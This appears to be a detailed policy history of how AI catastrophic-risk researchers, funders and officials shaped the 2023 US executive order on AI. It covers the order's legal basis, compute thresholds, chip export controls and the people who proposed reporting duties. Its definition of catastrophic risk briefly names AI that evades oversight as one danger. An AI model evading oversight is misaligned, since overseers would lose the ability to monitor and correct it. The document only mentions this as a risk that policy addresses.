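# How Catastrophic-Risk Ideas and People Shaped the 2023 US Executive Order on AI

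## What the order did and what counts as influence on it

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in areas ranging from visas to housing discrimination. It also required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

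The reporting duty resembles proposals from researchers worried about AI catastrophe, and people from the same circles had held White House posts before Biden signed the order. The resemblance could have several causes, and to judge between them, readers need to know what an executive order is, who writes it, and what evidence could connect a clause to a person or an organisation.

### What an executive order can do

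An executive order is a written instruction from the president, chiefly to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution grants the president or that Congress has delegated. To bind private companies in the United States, a president therefore usually needs an existing statute that covers them.

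Biden based the order's reporting duty for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Trump had invoked the same act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. For the rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows controls on foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

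Most of the rest of the order directs agencies to write guidance, publish reports and hire specialists. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to government, not to the private sector. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fall outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden could only encourage them to act. The order also could not provide new funding, because no executive order can draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

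Executive orders are also easy for later presidents to revoke. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into statute, but it could not agree on AI legislation. *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this as the reason the administration resorted to executive power. Trump revoked the AI order with one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which listed 78 revoked actions.

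Fairly junior people can put a clause into an executive order, though many others then have a chance to remove it. Richards, drawing on a scholar's interviews with former officials, writes that an order begins when the president asks an official for a draft or when an agency wants a policy that it cannot impose on other agencies by itself. An official writes the first version, and the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy across the executive branch, circulates it to other agencies. Three drafts with three rounds of comments are common. Justice Department lawyers then check the order's legality, and White House staff collect any remaining disagreements before the president decides whether to sign. The president is not usually involved directly in the wording.

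### A small part of a long document

The order sets out eight principles in section 2 and turns them into tasks in sections 4 to 11. Only a few parts deal mainly with catastrophic risk, which here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control, for example through engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks or AI that evades oversight.

The counts below come from *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), which lists the tasks that had a defined product.

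| Principle | Sections | Tasks | Main matter | Aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 | 12 | Testing standards, reports on powerful models, foreign cloud customers, biological and other weapons | Yes |
| Safety and security | 4.3, 4.5 to 4.8 | 15 | Critical infrastructure, labels for AI-made content, downloadable models, federal data, military and intelligence use | In part |
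| Innovation and competition | 5 | 21 | Visas for AI specialists, research funding, patents, small firms | No |
| Workers | 6 | 4 | Job losses, workplace monitoring | No |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | 9 | Policing and courts, public benefits, hiring, housing | No |
| Consumers | 8 | 9 | Health care, transport, education | No |
| Privacy | 9 | 6 | Personal data that agencies buy, privacy technology | No |
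| Government use of AI | 10 | 29 | Rules for agencies, chief AI officers, recruitment | No |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | 6 | Technical standards, work with other countries | No |

The twelve tasks make up about 11 per cent of the 111. Section 3(k) belongs with them, although it sets no task of its own. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable AI model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. The reporting duty applies to developers of such models.

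The boundary is imprecise. A broader count would add section 4.6, on models that anyone can download, and section 4.7, on federal data that might help someone build a weapon, for a total of 15. A narrower count would leave out parts of section 4.1, since its guidelines also cover everyday generative AI.

Counting tasks gives a demand that companies disclose their safety tests to the government the same weight as a demand for a report on transport, though the first matters more. Still, the proportions rule out attributing the whole order to people worried about catastrophe. Its opening statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, stifled competition and risks to national security, but not losing control of AI. Much of the civil rights material builds on earlier work that the order cites, such as the administration's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.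 The claim of influence worth testing concerns roughly a tenth of the order, including its most forceful provision.

### Training compute, model weights and red-teaming

That tenth relies on three technical ideas. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine its output for any input. Training begins with weights that are close to random. A computer runs the model on a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

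Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the process takes, often given in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, researchers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Training a model with 100 billion (10^11) weights on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The order's main compute threshold, above which the reporting duty applied, was 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, just under that threshold.

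The order also covered large computing clusters, meaning networked machines in one data centre that can train a model together, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum.

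Rule-makers find compute useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas someone has to test the finished model to find dangerous abilities. But compute is only a proxy for those abilities, and a developer with better methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a less accurate measure of danger as methods improve.

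Model weights matter for security because whoever copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. This is why the order required companies to report who held the weights and how they protected them.

Red-teaming is structured testing that tries to make a model fail or reveal dangerous abilities. A tester might pose as a novice and see how much the model will help with growing a pathogen, or ask it to find exploitable flaws in software. The White House's definition also covers discriminatory outputs, so a provision that mentions red-teaming is not necessarily about catastrophic risk.

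### The AI risk community and its institutions

The AI risk community consists of the researchers, funders, think-tank staff and officials who treat catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a priority. It has no membership list. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of that movement's members and donors prioritize AI, but plenty of people belong to only one of the two groups.

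Its main funder in these years was Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the effective altruism community among its causes, along with global health and animal rights. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

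Three research organisations recur in the history of the order:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its founding funder and studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security.
- RAND is far older and larger, a research organisation that grew out of a US Air Force project in the 1940s and still does much of its work for the federal government. It has also taken Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI.
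- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at Oxford University and became independent in 2021. Its researchers write about how governments might oversee the most capable models.

These organisations share a funder, but a grant record shows only who paid for the work. It does not show that the funder chose a paper's conclusions, let alone that an official adopted them.

### Four kinds of evidence

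The easiest evidence to check is a dated proposal. If a researcher published an idea in 2022 and the same idea appears in the order in 2023, the researcher did not get it from the order. But the dates don't show whether any drafter read the paper, or whether both texts drew on an earlier source. For example, an early think-tank paper in favour of a know-your-customer rule, which requires sellers to verify who their customers are, may not be the source of the order's rules on cloud customers. Harris and Jaikaran note that Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, had already proposed such a regime for cloud providers, and Biden's order builds on it by name. Dates can also mislead when a researcher who talks to officials publishes an idea that the officials were already considering.

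Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the match would be unlikely without borrowing. Any order about the misuse of AI would contain the words "biological weapons", so finding them in an earlier paper is almost no evidence. An unusual phrase or an odd combination of conditions is much stronger evidence. Numbers fall in between. An official who wanted a round number somewhat above the computation used to train the largest existing model had only two or three powers of ten to choose from, so a figure such as 10^26 is less distinctive than it looks.

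A documented role in drafting is more direct evidence of influence. Job records, meeting logs, emails and surviving drafts can show that a person had access to the text while it was being written. Presidents usually do little with the wording, so staff with access had real room to shape it. But access doesn't establish authorship, since the same official may have originated a clause, typed up a superior's instruction or argued against the final version. Text from an outside organisation may have survived several rounds of comments unchanged or been cut in the first. Only a sequence of drafts could settle the matter, and White Houses seldom release those.

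The remaining evidence is the participants' own accounts. Only these can explain motives and conversations that nobody wrote down, but they are also the least neutral evidence. A think tank has reason to tell its donors that its work changed policy, a White House has reason to present an order as the president's own, and critics who allege capture by a lobby have reason to exaggerate the lobby's role. An account is more trustworthy when the speaker gains nothing by it, when it was given at the time of the events, or when someone with opposing interests confirms it.

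### Source of an idea, cause of an outcome

All four kinds of evidence bear mainly on where an idea came from, rather than on counterfactual influence, which is the difference a person or group made compared with what would have happened without them. A group can be the source of an idea in the order and still have had no counterfactual influence, if the order would have been the same without it.

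Suppose a researcher was the first to write down 10^26 and an official copied it. The researcher is the source of the figure, but how much influence they had depends on what the official would have done otherwise. If the official would have picked 10^25, the researcher changed which companies had to report and how soon. If the official would have dropped the reporting duty for lack of a workable definition, the researcher is responsible for the duty itself. The documents would look the same in both cases. An official who never had an original idea about AI may also have had more influence than anyone, by knowing which statute could authorize a reporting rule or by defending the clause when another department wanted it removed.

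Other causes could also have led to an order of some kind, including public alarm about AI and the White House's own priorities. The CSIS analysis notes that the order built on voluntary commitments companies had already made. The government might have made those commitments mandatory whoever was on its staff. A claim of counterfactual influence therefore has to specify whether, without particular people or ideas, there would have been no order, no reporting requirement, no compute threshold, or only a delay of a few months. The evidence for such a claim is mostly indirect. It could include an early draft without the provision, a record of objections that a particular person overcame, or a comparable government that faced the same pressures without those people and acted differently.

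## Government posts and contacts before 2023

The officials most often connected with the order's catastrophic-risk provisions started working at the White House in 2021, when few voters or politicians were thinking about advanced AI. Several came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and two had worked at the research agency of the US intelligence services. Their first large project concerned computer chips and China.

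### Jason Matheny and the founding of CSET

Jason Matheny worked on threats to human survival well before he held a White House post. From 2009 to 2010 he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied such threats. He later joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies, and directed it from 2015 to 2018, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). As director he went back to Oxford to discuss AI safety and biosecurity, and the institute wrote that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk for some time. In 2016 he spoke at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, giving a talk that the movement's online forum lists as *Jason Matheny Government Driven Science and Technology*.

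Before turning to catastrophic risk, Matheny worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research on growing meat from cells. According to the Business for Good Podcast, he changed direction because he became convinced that technology would keep improving human and animal lives unless a catastrophe, such as a synthetic virus, stopped it.

Matheny was also an experienced official. He helped lead the government's 2016 plan for AI research and joined a White House committee on AI that the Trump administration set up in 2018, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. A new president could have picked him to run technology policy on that record alone.

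In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET under Matheny. On its web page for the grant, *Georgetown University*, the funder argued that governments would probably face growing demands to act on AI and that the outcome might depend on how well informed they were. It valued Matheny's standing in national security circles and believed that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. CSET's stated goals included preparing its staff for "key roles within the policy community", so moving people into government was part of the plan from the start.

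Open Philanthropy also wrote on the page that it worried heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful. It thought security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely.

These are the main grants to CSET up to 2021:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
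|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | Founding the centre |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million over two years | CyberAI programme |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million over three years | General support |

The last two Open Philanthropy grants are listed on pages from Open Philanthropy and in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These two grants and the founding grant total $101.92 million. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million, which would make the total $97 million, the figure some press reports use. On either figure, one donor supplied nearly all the money. The exception in the table is the Hewlett Foundation grant listed in *Georgetown University*, which paid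 for research on AI and cybersecurity, the programme that Ben Buchanan directed.

Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave the centre $38.92 million five months later. By then the centre had more than 50 full-time staff, and former colleagues were working at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Congress.

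### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny took three posts at once, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, NSC coordinator for the same area, and OSTP deputy director for national security. The NSC and OSTP posts let him work on both foreign policy and domestic science policy. He stayed until June 2022 and became president of RAND in July, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).

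Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET who had also worked at the Brookings Institution, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. CSET said his job was to assess America's competitive position in new technologies. Saif Khan, who had written for CSET on the chip supply chain, also joined the White House staff.

Chris McGuire was a State Department civil servant for a decade, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and the department lent him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to study AI and defence. He directed the commission's research while Matheny was a commissioner. McGuire then moved to the NSC and rose to deputy senior director.

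Jeff Alstott came to the White House from IARPA, where he managed programmes on AI, biosecurity and forecasting. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) lists his two White House posts without dates: director for technology and national security at the NSC, and assistant director for technology competition and risks at OSTP. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*, a biography from his time at the NSC, still describes him as a member of the intelligence community, so an intelligence agency had probably lent him to the White House. Tantum "Teddy" Collins, who had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also belonged to the White House group that formed in 2021.

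Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had written books on cyber conflict, joined through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. The specialist usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the two sides agree in writing how to share the cost.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) draws on records the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. It reports that Matheny hired Buchanan under the act, and that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits while the federal government reimbursed it each month. The government therefore paid for his White House work, whereas Open Philanthropy would have paid under a fellowship it funded. Critics later objected that Buchanan still had a job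 to return to at Georgetown, whose think tank relied on Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and he noted that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

### Why they bet on computing power

The group arrived with a shared belief that the amount of computing power used in training would largely determine how capable AI systems became. The belief came from a particular set of results. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, published measurements of how language models improve with scale. They measured a model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next token of text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve:

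loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is training compute, divided sensibly between a larger model and more data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of roughly 11 per cent. That is a modest gain for a large expense. The curve's regularity impressed readers, since it fitted models that differed more than a millionfold in compute. Before paying to train a bigger model, a developer could predict how much lower its loss would be.

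The formula does not show what a lower loss enables a model to do, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, provided evidence. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate. Given a few examples in its instructions, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or write simple code, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for each task.

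In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says these two results convinced him and others who were heading for the administration. An article he published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 supports this account, which might otherwise be put down to hindsight. It argued that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. In the interview, he also concedes that nobody could have proved the point in 2021.

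If the belief was right, chips were the obvious thing to restrict. Each further step in ability would take several times more computation than the last, so a country that could not buy advanced chips in bulk would fall further behind with every generation of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found the same reasoning at the NSC in its history of Biden's China policy, which is based partly on interviews with his officials. They expected small restrictions early on the curve to have large effects later. According to the history, these officials assumed an exponential link between computing power and ability. The OpenAI curve does not support a claim that strong, because it shows only that prediction errors shrink, and by less with each added unit of compute.

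### The chip controls of October 2022

The first Trump administration had already worked out much of the legal method. In 2019 it put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but suppliers said that chips made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere if American technology was used to make them. American rules then covered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's sales to Huawei.

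Meanwhile, analysts outside government were looking for wider uses of the same power. At CSET, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to restrict the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2021, the commission on which Matheny and McGuire served recommended export controls to Congress. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions on export controls outside the administration.

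That article draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. It reports that the group was told as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Someone senior therefore wanted such controls before the new staff had settled in. The plan later grew to cover AI chips themselves, using the foreign direct product rule to stop companies elsewhere from supplying them. The belief about computing power probably mattered most in the decision to add AI chips, since a government that only wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking could have restricted just the equipment.

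McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's economists to find the points in the supply chain where China had no substitute, and the laws the United States could use to block them. They also consulted the Pentagon, OSTP and, informally, the leading AI companies. By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology directorate had an internal strategy paper, which a committee of cabinet-level officials approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year.

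The government did not publish the controls until October 2022. The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but not on how far to go. The Treasury was the most vocal sceptic. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and they argued that cutting it off would push it to build its own chip industry faster. They wanted Chinese industry to remain dependent on American technology to give Washington bargaining power. NSC staff answered that President Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology and that continued sales would only help the Chinese military in the meantime. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned towards the Treasury's view. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lobbied so hard that one NSC official called the effort a "scorched-earth campaign".

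Biden sided with the NSC but asked for narrow measures. Former officials recall him telling staff to use a scalpel. The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022, which fits the Carnegie history if he approved the policy then and left the departments to argue over its details. The preparation also affected policy on Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan asked why the United States should not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia too, and it did so when Russia invaded Ukraine the following February.

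Two events in 2022 pushed officials to act on chip export controls. Nvidia was preparing full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted rules in place before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that the exercises made it clearer that the administration needed to act quickly. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. On 16 September Sullivan said in a speech that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

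The Commerce Department issued the full rules on 7 October. They restricted sales to China of high-performance AI chips, machines for making advanced chips, and parts and services for Chinese supercomputers. Officials would refuse most licences by default. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rules were meant to slow Chinese AI over a period of years, because each new generation of models would need more computing power than the last. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, did not agree to join until January 2023.

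The drafters got at least one technical detail wrong. The 2022 ban on AI chips applied only to chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on the speed of the connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023 with a limit that took account of a chip's performance relative to its area. Buchanan says he would have used that measure in 2022 had he known better.

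Officials began preparing the controls in 2021 and issued them less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so public alarm about chatbots cannot have caused them. This makes the controls the clearest case of a small group with technical convictions acting on AI before most people in politics cared about it.

Part of this account comes from the group's own members, who take pride in it, but people with less reason to flatter them also support it. A former official at Commerce, the department whose leaders wanted looser rules, said that Chhabra knew what he was doing from his first day. The Carnegie Endowment also describes the NSC's technology directorate as a central driver of the controls, in a history that draws partly on a senior Treasury official from the losing side.

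### Sullivan's support and the case without powerful AI

Buchanan gives much of the credit to Sullivan, who "gave us a lot of rope" while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine filled the news. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan says he expected from the beginning that technology and national security would be a defining issue, and created the NSC's technology directorate for that reason. He also praises staff who banged on his door so that crises would not crowd out long-term work such as chip controls. His account is compatible with Buchanan's but suggests that the staff kept attention on an existing priority and gave it technical content, without having to persuade a sceptical boss that technology mattered.

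They also did not have to persuade anyone that AI might soon match or surpass human beings. Buchanan stresses that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Officials justified the rules by pointing to nuclear weapons research and codebreaking, for which the same chips are useful, so a Pentagon planner who thought talk of AGI was nonsense could still support them.

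Officials' private reasoning probably went further than their public case. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden officials saw technology restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI. Buchanan disclosed in the interview that he now advises Anthropic and other companies, so he has some interest in presenting the policy as common sense. But his argument explains how the controls survived a long review by departments with very different views of AI. A reporting duty for AI developers would later have to pass a similar review.

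The controls are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because their main purpose was to keep China behind. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 against the kind of pursuit of superiority that Sullivan announced in 2022, so the controls are a poor example of a donor's wishes becoming law. Someone worried about catastrophe might still favour them, on the theory that a leading country can be more careful. Buchanan does describe the lead as a way to gain time, but mainly for American defence and intelligence agencies to put AI to use.

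### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On 4 October 2022, three days before the chip rules came out, OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Matheny had been a deputy director there until June, but other people, with different concerns, produced the Blueprint.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist known for her research on genetics, race and medicine, led the work on the Blueprint. She became OSTP's first deputy director for science and society in early 2021. That October she and Eric Lander, then the head of OSTP, publicly called for a bill of rights for a world full of AI. Lander resigned in February 2022, and Nelson ran the office until Arati Prabhakar succeeded him in October. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who studies how to detect and correct discrimination by algorithms, was one of the Blueprint's main authors and OSTP's assistant director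 for science and justice. Their staff held public panels and listening sessions and asked for written comments on biometric technology, such as face recognition. By contrast, officials developed the export controls in near secrecy to keep China from learning their scale.

The Blueprint's five principles are that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system affects them, and a human alternative where appropriate. The principles are not binding, and a notice at the front states that the document is not official government policy.

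The Blueprint's scope shows how far apart the two groups were. It covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, whatever technology the systems use. A formula that screens tenants is covered even if it needs very little computing power. Training compute, which was so important to Buchanan and his colleagues, doesn't affect whether the Blueprint covers a system.

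The two groups overlapped on testing. The principle on safe and effective systems calls for testing before deployment, continued monitoring and independent evaluation, so testing AI systems before public use also had supporters in the White House who came to the idea through civil rights and consumer protection. A general demand for testing in the 2023 order could therefore have come from either group.

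### Who remained in January 2023

By the start of 2023, some of the group worked in government and the rest worked for outside organisations. The table gives each person's position on 1 January and the evidence on whether they belonged to the AI risk community.

| Person | Main background | On 1 January 2023 | Tie to the AI risk community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Global health, IARPA, CSET | President of RAND | Strong and long-standing |
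| Jeff Alstott | IARPA | Uncertain; at RAND by September 2023 | Strong by 2023 |
| Ben Buchanan | Cybersecurity scholar, CSET | White House | Partial |
| Tarun Chhabra | Foreign policy, CSET | NSC | Worked at CSET; mainly a security specialist |
| Saif Khan | Chip supply chains, CSET | In government | Worked at CSET; mainly a chip specialist |
| Chris McGuire | State Department | In government | None evident; security specialist |
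| Teddy Collins | DeepMind | Uncertain | Unclear |
| Alondra Nelson | Sociology | OSTP, until February 2023 | None evident; civil rights and social effects |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Algorithmic fairness | Brown University | None evident; civil rights |

Matheny is the clearest case. He held his Oxford post and gave his conference talk years before any White House job, and he gave a public lecture about CSET at CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats a description of him as a "luminary" of effective altruism, but his own work is better evidence than a label other people gave him.

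The evidence for Alstott comes later, from September 2023, when he testified that without safeguards AI could eventually enable a lone actor to cause a pandemic that killed millions. His OSTP title included the word "risks", and his IARPA portfolio had covered both AI and biosecurity, so he probably had this concern before he moved to RAND. Neither fact shows any attachment to effective altruism.

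Buchanan is harder to classify, but he is best described as a national-security specialist who took catastrophic misuse seriously. He came to AI from work on cyber conflict, and most of his arguments concern American advantage over China. But he also holds that part of government's job is to manage unlikely disasters that nobody else has a reason to prevent, and he names bioterrorism and cyberattacks as the ones AI might cause.

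Having worked at CSET is weak evidence of whether Chhabra or Khan worried about AI. The centre hired people for their knowledge of security as much as for their worry about AI, and its founding staff included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and a retired judge of the military appeals court. Chhabra was still speaking for the administration on technology competition at Brookings (2022) a week before the chip rules appeared.

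Buchanan served in the White House for all four years of Biden's term, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*, and later became its special adviser on AI. Matheny, who had the group's longest record of concern about catastrophe, had by then been out of government for six months. Any contribution he made to a 2023 order had to go through officials still in government, one of whom he had hired.

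## Where the 10^26 threshold came from

Matheny had left the White House, but as president of RAND he still advised Congress. He testified about AI three times between March and June 2023, and in June he suggested that companies report any training run above 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same number four months later. The match is only limited evidence that the order's drafters took their threshold from RAND, because an official with the White House's stated aim would probably have arrived at 10^26 without reading anyone's testimony.

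### From tracking chips to counting operations

On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny warned a Senate committee that someone could steal or subvert the hardware that runs AI. He wanted the government to treat this hardware as critical infrastructure and to consider tracking where it went and how its owners used it, but he did not yet propose a numerical threshold. That same month, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, published a related scheme for checking limits on large training runs, in which chips would keep records for inspectors to examine.

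On 17 April Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). He favoured licences for large clusters of chips and for developing "frontier" (the most capable) models. He also suggested controlling the export of models above a compute threshold, which he set at the amount $1 billion could buy, then roughly 10^27 operations. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, soon brought the list to a wider audience in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023).

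Muehlhauser wrote that he spoke for himself, not for Open Philanthropy or the AI company Anthropic, where he was a board member. He added that none of the ideas was original to him and that experts had started drafting the details of most of them. His list is therefore good evidence of what the AI risk community was discussing that spring, but not of who first had the ideas.

Two days later Matheny recommended to a Senate armed services subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters, or weights.

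The number of bit operations is the number of ordinary operations multiplied by the bit length, which is how many binary digits each number has. Developers mostly train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so 10^27 bit operations equals about 6 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 ordinary operations. The October 2022 chip controls similarly rated chips by multiplying operations per second by bit length. Matheny probably took the unit from those controls, which his White House colleagues had designed while he worked there.

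He repeated the list to the House science committee on 22 June in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this time with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no reference to the Defense Production Act. The new threshold was a tenth of the earlier one, but the change made little substantive difference.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a fuller system of safety standards, registration, reporting and perhaps licences for models that might seriously threaten public safety. An appendix discussed how a law could identify such models before anyone trained them. It made no definite recommendation, but said one simple approach would be to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations. It also suggested exempting every model below the same figure, again only as an example,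 so that small and academic developers could be certain the rules did not apply to them.

Alstott, by then at RAND, testified on 19 September that developers should have to protect models above 10^26 operations from theft and submit them to independent assessment. He described that level as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also raised the minimum size of a reportable cluster to 10,000 chips.

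Some people in these circles wanted a lower threshold. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (October 2023) suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute used for existing models such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Training threshold | Cluster threshold | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny | None | None | Track AI hardware |
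| 17 April | Muehlhauser | $1 billion of compute, about 10^27 operations | No figure | Export controls; licences |
| 19 April | Matheny | 10^27 bit operations, about 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | Reporting |
| 22 June | Matheny | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | Reporting |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 operations, as an example | None | Safety standards, registration |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips | Security, independent assessment |
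| October | Egan and Heim | Level of GPT-4 or Claude 2 | None | Customer checks by cloud companies |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second | Reporting |

### The people behind *Frontier AI Regulation*

The July paper has 24 authors. Four listed GovAI among their affiliations, four listed OpenAI and two listed Google DeepMind. Shavit had contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. Companies that would have to obey the rules helped write the proposal, and Anderljung and colleagues named industry influence over regulators as a danger of their approach. Another author, Kevin Wolf, was a lawyer who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under Obama.

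Tantum Collins is the author most closely connected to the order's history. He had belonged to the White House technology group that formed in 2021, and by July 2023 he was affiliated with Harvard. Another 35 people are thanked in the acknowledgements, including Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the October proposal for a lower threshold, is also thanked.

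These lists show who was talking to whom, but they aren't evidence of agreement. According to a note under the authors' names, being listed does not imply endorsing every claim, which mattered for a group this varied. One author, Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI, later became the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Jeremy Howard, one of the people thanked, publicly opposed regulation of this kind the same month.

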